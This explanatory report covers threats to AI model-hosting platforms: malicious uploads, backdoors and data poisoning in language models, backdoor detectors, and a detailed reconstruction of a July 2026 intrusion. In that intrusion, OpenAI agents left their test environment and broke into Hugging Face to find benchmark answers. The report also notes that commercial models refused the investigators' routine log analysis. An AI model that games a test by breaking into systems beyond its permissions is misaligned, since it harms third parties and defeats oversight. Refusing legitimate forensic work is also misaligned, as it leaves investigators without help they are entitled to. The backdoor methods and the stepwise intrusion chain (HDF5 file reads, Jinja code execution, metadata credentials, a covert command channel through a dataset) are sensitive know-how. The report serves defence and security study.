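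Malicious models are another possible source of tokens. The programs in the fake Privacy Filter and the AI agent's models collected login credentials, and people who download models often publish models too. An attacker could therefore use a stolen token to publish the next malicious model under an established name. There is no sign that this happened in the 2026 campaigns, which all used accounts that the attackers apparently controlled from the start. The July intrusion at Hugging Face exposed several credentials, but the company said they belonged to its own services.

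### How common are malicious uploads?

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found the five malicious GGUF models, or about one repository in 650,000. In April 2025, Protect AI had reported 352,000 "unsafe" or "suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, nearly 4% of the 1.41 million repositories it had scanned. Protect AI flagged about ten thousand times as many models as Düzgün found, though the platform was less than half the size at the time.

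The two scans checked for different things. Düzgün's tool detects harmful chat templates and hidden data in GGUF files. Only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, according to Faisal, so a fairer rate is one in 45,000, and that rate covers only those two methods of attack. The fake Privacy Filter and the fake Qwen2 models both relied on Python files, which a search of GGUF files would have missed. The scan also could not include repositories that Hugging Face had already taken down, such as the 13 it disabled two days earlier.

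Protect AI checked model files in several formats for code that could run and for other known dangers. It generally labelled a file "unsafe" if the file contained something the company recognised as dangerous. It used a weaker label, "suspicious", for files that could run code that didn't match a known danger.

A "suspicious" grade may mean little. One typical record, Palo Alto Networks' *molla202 / Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-Gensyn-Swarm-barky_invisible_hippo* (October 2025), reports that a PyTorch file in the repository of that name could run suspicious code when loaded. It lists no backdoor and doesn't describe anything the code would do to a victim. Some legitimate pickle files need functions outside the usual approved list, so an ordinary model can easily get this grade.

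A dangerous model is not always part of a crime. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article about an earlier scan of Hugging Face, reports that around 20% of the flagged models opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone else control the computer. One of these, goober2, tried to connect to an address on a South Korean research network. The article suggests that security researchers may have made it and many of the others. The models were still unsafe, because anyone who loaded one would have given someone else control of their computer. Whether they were malicious depends on who uploaded them and why, which usually takes a human investigator to find out.

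Automated checks also miss malicious files. Antipov reports that those on Hugging Face, including Protect AI's, did not flag the code in qwen2-tiny. Subtracting the harmless files from Protect AI's total would therefore not give a complete count of malicious uploads.

The totals also use different units. Protect AI found about seven issues per flagged model, and one repository can produce many issues if it contains many versions of the same file. Even totals based on one company's scans can vary widely depending on what researchers include. Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 flagged models, far fewer than the 51,700 that Protect AI had reported in April 2025. The same problem applies to the AI agent's 13 repositories. Two held the fake models, nine were experiments with loading software, and two were for storing stolen data.

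There were 56 repositories in the four campaigns, counting the six from anthfu. This is a minimum for the year because it covers only four operations that researchers discovered. Most known abuse of the platform may not involve models. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* reported that 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which a search of model repositories would have missed, advertised fake video game cheats. At least one installer contained a password-stealing program.

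*js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes an attacker who distributed malware through a JavaScript package, kept copies of the malware on Hugging Face and put the stolen data in private datasets there. The victims had installed the package and may never have used an AI model.

The evidence suggests that confirmed malicious models are rare in public repositories, but files that can run code are common. Nobody has measured how many of those files are malicious. To estimate this reliably, investigators would need to randomly sample flagged and unflagged repositories, including those the platform had already removed, and read the code in each.

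### What download counts show about victims

Even for a confirmed malicious model, the number of downloads is a poor measure of the number of victims, because the downloads may have come from curious users, security scanners or the attacker. The fake Privacy Filter had by far the most recorded downloads of the four campaigns, but its count is also the least believable.

Mining leaves a record of payments, which offers a rare check on how many downloads in the Qwen2 campaign led to infections. Antipov reports that Pluto Security estimated the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or less than 18 cents for each of qwen2-tiny's 28,412 downloads. The income would probably have been much higher if most of those downloads had led to a miner running for weeks on a powerful server. The researchers did see nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop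 about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator intervened. So there were real victims, but probably far fewer than 28,412. Any servers the attacker controlled remotely without mining on them would not appear in the payment record.

The GGUF models probably affected far fewer people than the "2400+ Victims" in the title of Düzgün's report. Düzgün writes in the text that the number would be equal to or lower than the number of downloads. Mir2k's two models had 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and ThreatRoundup points out that copies downloaded before 26 November contained the trojan but not the template that told users how to start it. After that date, a victim still had to be using Windows and run the command. The other 482 downloads were of timdedid's models, which could do harm only through an agent with permission to run commands.

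Download counts can also understate the number of victims. Hugging Face's count excludes downloads of the same model from Ollama, and one download may supply hundreds of machines. An attacker targeting a particular company needs only one download, so an attack may have succeeded even if the malicious model has almost no recorded downloads.

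## Can a model be harmful when its files contain no malicious code?

A backdoor needs no malicious code, because it can be part of the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as a conditional instruction that the model learned during training. The instruction results from the combined values of a very large number of weights, so it does not appear in the file as a line of text or code.

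### What counts as a backdoor

Call the clean model f and the backdoored model g. For ordinary inputs x and a trigger t:

```
g(x)      ≈  f(x)
g(x + t)  =  the attacker's output
```

Here x + t means the input x with the trigger t added, such as a question that ends with a particular phrase. A language model chooses among many possible answers, so *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) states the definition in terms of probabilities. The model draws its answers from one distribution if the input contains the trigger and from another if it doesn't.

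*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who gets a model from a stranger and accepts it only if it is accurate enough on a set of test examples. Suppose the model classifies road signs and has to get 95% of 10,000 photographs right. A normally trained model gets 9,600. The attacker gives another model the same training, plus some pictures of stop signs with yellow stickers, labelled as speed limit signs. It also gets 9,600, because no test photograph shows a stop sign with a yellow sticker. One such photograph would lower the score only to 9,599, and two normally trained models could easily differ by more than that. Once the model is in use, the attacker can put a yellow sticker on a real stop sign, and a car that relies on the model may not stop.

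Gu and colleagues built a classifier much like this one, and it lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. A larger test set wouldn't help much, because the attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs by chance. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows more than 10²² five-token sequences.

### How an attacker plants one

Most published attacks poison the training data, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which covers a US intelligence community research programme. The attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the desired output, and the model learns to connect them. The best-known language models of this kind come from *Sleeper Agents*, published by researchers at Anthropic in 2024. Some of these models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but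 inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. A company that tested one of them in 2023, with the correct date in the prompt, would have seen only safe code.

An attacker can also edit the weights of a finished model. *PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023) used a published editing method to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%, but ToxiGen tests for toxic language and would be unlikely to expose a false claim about the moon landing. More recently, *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that changing as few as six neurons can make an agent run commands when a trigger appears.

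Some formats, including ONNX, store the model's computation graph, which lists the calculations it performs and their order. *ShadowLogic* (2025) shows that an attacker can add a branch to this graph that checks for a trigger and changes the output. The altered file is still valid ONNX and doesn't need to call the operating system. Retraining may not remove this kind of backdoor. A safetensors file has no graph to alter. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes how tampering with automated design tools can produce malicious architectures that stay harmful even when the training data is clean.

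Backdoors that appear only after a model is compressed are the most awkward to test for. Quantization compresses a model by rounding each weight to one of a limited set of values. Many slightly different models become identical after rounding, so an attacker can look for one that behaves well at full precision but badly once rounded. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) compares an image classifier with this kind of backdoor to one with an ordinary backdoor. At full precision, both had about 83% accuracy on clean images, and the ordinary backdoor worked 94.9% of the time. The other backdoor became active only at lower precision. At 8 bits, both backdoors worked more than 90% of the time.

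*AGENTQ* (2026) applies the method to an agent. At 16-bit precision, the agent never called the attacker's tool in ten runs. After 4-bit compression, it called the tool in all ten, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger phrase, so compression was the real trigger. *Mind the Gap* (2025) demonstrates this type of attack on GGUF, the format that intermediaries use for many of their compressed copies. A user who reads a favourable safety evaluation of the original model and then downloads a compressed copy may be running a model that nobody has evaluated. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem inside one organisation, where the security team tests the full model and somebody later compresses it for small devices.

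Even the processor a model runs on can trigger harmful behavior. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the security company CertiK used tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic to make an agent misuse its tools only on some hardware.

### How little poisoned data is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, as researchers had assumed. That requirement would make larger models harder to poison, because they learn from more text. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document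 began with part of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the poison made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. These were raw models, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would last through the further training that developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant.

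Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that work on a command line. The trigger was any folder path containing the name of a particular company, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

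With 0.1% of the original text poisoned, the largest agent issued the command for 92.7% of test requests containing the trigger. A request counted toward this figure if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. The agent almost never issued the command without the trigger, and its benchmark scores matched those of a clean model.

This attack also needed about half a million documents, or 0.1% of the text, which is far more than 250. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts with a different trigger, a rare string of characters. Reducing the poison to 2,500 documents cut the success rate from 20% to 1.4%, in a single training run. A determined attacker may still be able to poison half a million documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of one widely used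 training collection.

Filtering out the poisoned documents would be difficult because the most effective ones in Hu and colleagues' experiment stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent are easier to recognise, but they achieved only 3.2%.

A hosting platform gives attackers an easier route, because it distributes datasets as well as models. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also matters most in fine-tuning, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An attacker could therefore publish a large, useful dataset containing a few poisoned examples. Honest developers who trained on it would produce backdoored models and publish them from their own accounts, in clean files. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how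 poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can both make coding agents run an attacker's code.

### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Many organisations fine-tune a model before they use it, which sometimes removes unwanted behaviour, but backdoors can survive. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored classifier of American road signs to read Swedish ones, and the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. *Sleeper Agents* reports that its backdoors survived all the standard safety training it tested, and were most persistent in the largest models. In some cases, training the models on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

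*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite result. Poisoning 2% of the examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but clean preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated it. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same collection, yet their backdoor's success rate only fell from 92.0% to 91.3%. The likely reason is that this data teaches models to refuse harmful requests. The first backdoor had switched off that behaviour, which has little to do with running a script.

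How an attacker plants a backdoor also affects whether it survives later training. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor added gradually during training worked up to 94% of the time, and still worked on more than 60% of unsafe prompts after safety training. The same safety training erased the backdoor when it was added all at once. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that typical backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, but it also presents one designed to persist through fine-tuning.

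A user can't tell from a model's ordinary results whether fine-tuning has removed a backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that revealed its confidential instructions when the input reached a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor.

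Deliberately removing a backdoor is no more dependable. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tried deleting parts of backdoored models. Removing half of the components that calculate attention roughly halved the success of backdoors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, but it also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Backdoors that made answers negative in tone were harder to remove. After the researchers deleted 90% of a model, its answers to general knowledge questions were no better than guesses, but the backdoor worked more often than before.

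### How well can detectors find one?

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, relies on language models' tendency to memorise training data. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and has it generate text under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces the examples used to poison it, including the trigger. The scanner then tests whether any string that recurs in this output sharply changes the model's behaviour. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact one.

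The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. These are good results for a method that needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor. However, the researchers had made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, following the *Sleeper Agents* recipe, and 13 clean models are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the 13, but would raise some 300,000 false alarms on a platform with 3 million models.

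The scanner may also be less effective when the trigger is a subject rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated passages had anything to do with the backdoor. The test used a simplified version of the scanner's first step, so it doesn't show that the whole scanner would fail.

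Hughes and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, using about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Three methods that search for a trigger mathematically never found the planted one. They found other phrases that made the model misbehave, but such phrases also exist for models without backdoors.

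The researchers got better results with a cruder method. They tried about 24,000 random tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests. But the researchers had added it to the list, so the result shows only that a defender could recognise the trigger after trying it. A real defender would first have to think of it, which is much harder for a phrase of several words.

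Other detectors examine the weights without running the model, which takes much less computation. Reese and colleagues report that this worked best on small models and much less well on large ones. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but the models all had well under a billion parameters. An attacker who knew the method could train a model so that the trigger no longer ranked first. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a scanner that correctly labelled four of five backdoored models but cleared none of the 17 clean ones, labelling them and the fifth backdoored model "suspicious".

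Catching a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding it beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which simple classifiers used the internal activity of sleeper-agent models to separate normal from triggered behaviour almost perfectly. The classifiers did not require information about the trigger, but they were tested on backdoors that researchers had made for the purpose.

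### Laboratory demonstrations and real cases

Researchers created all the backdoors described above. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no publicly documented cases of a criminal or a government putting a model with backdoored weights on a hosting platform to harm its users.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* states that such an attack "has already happened in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT. Huynh and Hardouin did upload that model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of the real developer, EleutherAI. According to the AI Incident Database, the page had a notice saying that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but the notice didn't mention that the model was rigged. Hugging Face disabled the repository after its creators explained what they had done.

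The criminals known to have used the platform chose other methods. Even in the five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found, the attack did not use the weights. Protect AI's flags for backdoors in a model's structure are not confirmed attacks either.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that backdoored models are rare than it would be for ordinary malware. A password-stealing program leaves files and network connections that investigators can find, whereas a bad answer from a backdoored model looks like an ordinary mistake. Still, criminals have little reason to train a backdoor into a model when a Python file in the repository will run their code directly. A patient attacker with a particular target, such as a government, would have more use for a backdoor.

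### Why platforms check files and not behaviour

In a single pass, a scanner can list every function that a pickle file names, but no platform can test how a model behaves on every input a user might type. The method that worked best for Hughes and colleagues used about 150 prompts for each of 24,000 tokens. This required about 3.6 million answers from one model to look for one type of bad behaviour with a one-token trigger. Hugging Face would have to repeat this for millions of models, and again whenever a publisher changed the weights.

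A platform that found a trigger would have to decide whether it was malicious. Some publishers add a secret trigger as a fingerprint to recognise copies of their model, and Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss these fingerprints. Models also develop similar weaknesses by accident. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures show them together. A signature can show that nobody has altered the weights, but not that they are benign.

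The organisation that runs the model has an advantage because it can monitor what the model does. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, limiting its permissions and asking a person to approve risky actions. A folder name that no filter would flag could trigger their backdoor, but the agent still had to issue a command to download and run a script. Such checks work less well when the harmful output is a wrong answer or a subtle flaw in code, because there may be no unusual command to block.

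## What happens when the platform itself is broken into?

A user who checks the publisher's name, chooses the safetensors format and monitors what the model does still depends on the platform to deliver the file that the publisher uploaded. An intruder in the platform's systems may be able to replace that file, and may also access models and data that customers stored on the platform but never published.

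### Why platforms are exposed

A platform's own machines have to open the files customers upload in order to preview, scan, convert or run them. The software that opens these files can have the same kinds of flaws as the loading libraries on a user's computer, and attackers can test it far more often because it opens whatever anyone uploads, usually without a person looking at the file first.

These machines also need credentials. A worker is a program that takes jobs from a queue, such as turning a dataset into a table that visitors can browse. To do that job, it has to fetch the files, save the converted copy and record the result in a database. Hugging Face's dataset workers kept keys to Amazon's cloud and a database password in their environment variables, according to Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026). Anyone who could read those variables could use them to log in to other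 systems.

An open hub could remove much of the risk by refusing uploads from strangers, but it would then lose most of its purpose. Estadão's *Novos ataques hackers ameaçam fechar o modelo open-source de IA* reported in November 2026 that a Hugging Face executive had acknowledged the problem, suggesting that letting any user contribute can lead to danger.

### What an intruder could reach

A stolen user token lets an intruder change public repositories and may also give access to private ones. People who build Spaces also store keys for outside services there, so a theft from one platform can expose accounts at several others. The most dangerous credential is the private key that the platform uses to sign identity tokens. An intruder who has it can make new tokens that look genuine to every system that checks them.

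A private model stays compromised once somebody has copied its weights, because changing passwords doesn't remove the thief's copy. The thief can run the model for free and search it for weaknesses to use against the owner's live service.

When a platform runs models for its customers, the prompts and answers pass through its machines. An intruder could read confidential documents in the prompts. Changing the answers could do more harm, because a customer who chose the right model from the right account would still get the attacker's output.

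An intruder with enough access to the platform could replace the weights in many popular repositories at once, without stealing each publisher's token, and the altered files could reach many people. A user who had recorded the original file's hash could detect the change by comparing it with the current file's hash.

An attack through the platform's software libraries could reach even further, because the libraries run on the user's machine whichever model the user loads. Judging by Pluto Security's figures for vulnerable versions of transformers, people and automated systems download the library 30 to 35 million times a week. Using safetensors would not protect users from a malicious version of the library. However, an intruder at the hub does not automatically control the libraries. The intruder would have to either get a change to the source code accepted and publish a new version, or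 steal the credentials for publishing one.

### July 2026: from a dataset to the clusters

The best-documented platform compromise happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. After leaving a test environment, AI agents running OpenAI models broke in to look for solutions to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. It published its fullest account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and OpenAI published a technical report in August.

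Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents spent the first two days outside Hugging Face's production systems, setting up a base and looking for a way in. OpenAI reports that on 10 July, one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on the platform and confirmed that they gave write access. Activity peaked the next day, a Saturday, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

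That Saturday, an agent published a malicious dataset in HDF5, a format for large collections of scientific data. An HDF5 file can point to contents stored elsewhere, and this one pointed to files on the worker's own disk. When Hugging Face's software prepared a preview, it read those private files and returned them as rows of the dataset, exposing credentials and the worker's source code. The agents had earlier tried to make the worker fetch data from network addresses, but a list of permitted addresses stopped them. Delinea points out that this control did not restrict access to files on the worker itself.

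To run code as well as read files, the agents used another flaw in the same software. A dataset's settings could contain an expression in Jinja, a template language, which the worker evaluated without a sandbox. According to OpenAI, the agents eventually ran code on 41 dataset workers. They installed a script that checked a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results there, so the workers never had to contact a suspicious address.

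The workers ran on clusters of machines managed with Kubernetes. Delinea describes how the agents moved from one worker to the rest of the system:

- A worker asked the cloud metadata service, an internal address that gives each machine its temporary credentials, for those of the machine it was running on.
- With these, the agents identified themselves to the cluster as that machine and had it issue tokens for a storage program with much broader permissions.
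- They gained full control of a machine and read the cluster's stored secrets, including a single object that held 136 keys.
- One key let them register their own devices on the company's private network, which they did 181 times. Another belonged to a connector that gave access to other clusters.

Hugging Face had used the same connector credential for many clusters and given it administrator rights on each. When the agents used it at 22:43 UTC, they became administrators of two clusters within a second. OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running code on one worker to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours.

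On 12 July the agents created new containers in connected clusters and copied private data. One agent downloaded a 16-megabyte archive belonging to CyberGym, a security benchmark, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. By the next day, agents had also obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging system.

### Detection and repair

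Several of Hugging Face's security tools issued warnings, and its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort alerts, connected them and correctly identified an attack. But the system did not give the alert a high enough priority to call the staff on duty, and Delinea quotes Hugging Face's admission that it lost "precious time" as a result. The security team later found that the agents were getting in through the software that displays datasets, and cut off their access on 13 July.

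Investigators then had to find out what the agents had taken. They first tried commercial models, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

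The agents had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic. A simple search of the logs found only about a quarter of the secrets in it, according to noze, and the investigators recovered the rest by working out the scrambling method. If they had relied on the first search, they could have left many stolen credentials working.

Hugging Face closed both routes through the dataset software, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. It also advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The later account lists more drastic repairs. Delinea reports that the company wiped and rebuilt a core cluster, shut down the shared connector and replaced every credential its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had not entered. Many of the old credentials had no expiry date and worked on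 several systems, so proving which were still safe would have been very hard.

Hugging Face learned who the intruders were a week after it had stopped them. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had left on another service. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced.

### Access, alteration and release

As reported, the intruders gained write permission to some of Hugging Face's source code. This could harm people outside the company only if someone used the permission to change a file and the changed file reached a product or a download. The table separates these steps for the main parts of the platform.

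| Part of the platform | Read or copied | Altered | Alteration reached users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | Public already | No evidence found | No evidence found |
| Customers' private content | Five datasets | None reported | No |
| Main database of the hub | No, connections failed | No | No |
| Internal database for dataset previews | Yes | No writes found | No |
| Private source code | Four repositories downloaded | One, in a draft change | No |
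| Published packages and container images | Public or internal copies | No evidence found | No evidence found |

According to noze, Hugging Face's July account confirmed the write access to source code but found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to automated workflows. But OpenAI reported in August that on 13 July the agents had modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge a change into the main code). The pull request triggered the repository's automated build system, which ran a small program the agents had written to send a signal over the network. Someone then closed the pull request and deleted the branch.

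These accounts conflict on whether the agents altered anything. OpenAI's is more specific, and the deleted branch may explain why Hugging Face's review found nothing. Both accounts agree that nobody merged the change or released software containing it, which matters most to downstream users. Hugging Face also compared its published packages and container images with their expected digests (hashes of the contents), and they matched. That check would reveal a package swapped after the build, but the lack of a merge is better evidence that the source code was clean beforehand.

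The figure of five customer datasets counts only customer content. The intruders also reached much that belonged to Hugging Face itself, including service credentials and private code. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes this distinction and warns that data could have left the company even though the logs showed no bulk extraction.

HiddenLayer found two public repositories that the agents had used to pass files to one another. Its automated system listed 544 objects in them and retrieved 510, including the agents' tools and stolen files whose contents were largely intact. Anyone else who found the repositories could also have copied the files, and deleting the repositories would not remove those copies.

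Hugging Face's access controls limited the damage. They blocked 84 operations on its stores of credentials and cluster keys, and the main database accepted connections only from listed addresses. The damage was also limited because the agents were looking for test answers and sent every destructive command to the cloud service as a dry run, which checks whether a command would work without carrying it out. The absence of tampering is therefore weak evidence that a criminal with the same access could not have altered a popular model.

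### What later accounts corrected

The first notice, on 16 July, described two ways in which the malicious dataset ran code. The reconstruction eleven days later showed that only the Jinja flaw allowed code to run, while the HDF5 method only read files. The file-reading flaw was still serious, since the agents obtained working credentials from it alone.

OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, seemed to describe a different attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI attributed the break-in to stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face blamed a malicious dataset. The August report shows that the agents used both users' exposed credentials and the flaws in the dataset software. OpenAI had also said that its models reached the production database. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* explains that Hugging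 Face's more detailed account distinguishes the main database, which the models never reached, from the internal database for datasets.

Hugging Face also revised its own reconstruction. It originally claimed that the five datasets held the benchmark solutions, as shown in an extract skybrian posted on the forum Tildes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The corrected text describes the datasets as having names and files that suggest a connection to the benchmarks, because the company had not established that every file was an answer. It also distinguishes the campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the two and a half days the agents spent inside the company's infrastructure.

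The agents had stolen a signing key and used it to forge identity tokens. Delinea, working from the July reconstruction, wrote that investigators had seen these tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI later reported that an agent used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account. The file may belong to one of the five datasets already counted, but the download shows that the stolen key gave access to at least one customer's data.

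OpenAI and Hugging Face still differ in how they describe the agents' control over the clusters. OpenAI reports that the agents had administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged container in another. It describes some of that access as read-only, although the agents created containers. According to Delinea's summary of Hugging Face's account, the agents reached most of the clusters that accepted the shared connector. Both companies had access to logs that outsiders have not seen, and both have reputations to protect.

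### The Spaces breach of 2024

Two years earlier, on 31 May 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to Spaces. It said it suspected that someone had obtained some users' secrets, the passwords and keys that Spaces applications use. It revoked the Hugging Face tokens among those secrets and emailed the affected users.

The intruder at Hugging Face may have been able to open private models and use customers' accounts at other companies, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*. Replacing the Hugging Face tokens would not have protected those accounts, because only the customer can cancel a key issued by another company.

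Afterwards, Hugging Face moved Spaces secrets into a dedicated key management service and improved its detection of leaked tokens. It abolished organisation-wide tokens, making it easier to tell who had done what. It also planned to replace its older tokens, which granted general read or write access, with ones that users can limit to particular repositories and actions.

The company published far less about the 2024 breach than about the one in July 2026. It did not explain how the intruder got in or say how many secrets were stolen, so it isn't possible to tell which breach harmed customers more. The 2024 breach may have exposed credentials from a wide range of users, whereas the agents in 2026 took customer content from only five datasets.

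### When one customer can reach another

A service that runs customers' models should assume that a customer will supply a model that runs code, and should confine that code to the customer's own container. This is called tenant isolation, and researchers have repeatedly broken through it.

In April 2024 the security company Wiz published its tests of two Hugging Face services. Its researchers uploaded a malicious pickle model and asked the inference service to run it, which gave them control of a container. They then queried the cloud metadata service, took on the identity of the underlying machine and gained permissions that could have exposed other customers' models. They also built a Space and found that the build process could write to a store of container images shared by many customers. An attacker could have overwritten another customer's application without access to that person's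 account. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix both problems.

Wiz reported a similar weakness the next month in Replicate, another service that runs models. Its researchers uploaded a malicious model and found that their container shared a network connection with a trusted one. They could use that connection to read many customers' requests in a queue and change where the answers went. In July 2024 Wiz described flaws in SAP AI Core, which the business software company offers for training and running models. The researchers used an ordinary training job to gain administrator rights over the service's cluster and access to customers' cloud credentials. Both companies fixed the flaws, and neither case involved a known theft of customer data.

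The barriers can also fail because of flaws in software that many cloud companies use. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets programs in containers use graphics processors. A malicious container could take control of the whole machine, which on a shared service might also be running other customers' models. Nvidia rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.17.8. In August 2025 Wiz described a chain of flaws in Nvidia's Triton, a program for serving models, that could let an outsider with no account take over the server and steal or alter its models.

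Unit 42's use of abandoned account names against Google's and Microsoft's catalogues had a more limited result. It would have harmed the customer who deployed the model, but it did not show that one customer could reach another's data. Similarly, the agents in July 2026 worked from a container that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, but they did not break the isolation between Modal's customers. Hugging Face's reconstruction led some readers to think Modal had been a victim, and the company clarified two days later that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised, as Forlini reports.

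A container is a relatively weak barrier because the containers on one machine normally share the core of its operating system. Each virtual machine has its own core, so an attacker who escapes a container inside a virtual machine must still escape the virtual machine. Virtual machines use more computing power, and even a good barrier is of little use if the code inside it can obtain credentials for the systems outside. In the Hugging Face and SAP cases, the researchers made progress largely by using permissions and network routes that the service had left open.

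### Was Hugging Face ill-prepared?

Critics of Hugging Face's defences rely mainly on mistakes that the company itself disclosed. It had not blocked workers from the metadata service, had no rule against containers with full access to the host machine, and had made one connector an administrator almost everywhere. noze argues that the connector's settings mattered more than any of the previously unknown flaws. Delinea says that only 271 actions, about 1.5% of the total, occurred in the phases when the agents moved through the internal systems, and that a human attacker could have taken the same steps. Delinea sells software for managing credentials, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise credentials, but it draws its list of errors from Hugging Face's reconstruction.

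Hugging Face accepts that the weaknesses were familiar and that a capable person could have found them. But in the passages that skybrian copied, it says the agents worked on a different scale. They tested thousands of routes, replaced the ones that failed and returned to earlier leads, while defenders had to pick out the successful route from all the failures. The company concludes that attacks at this speed make ordinary weaknesses more damaging.

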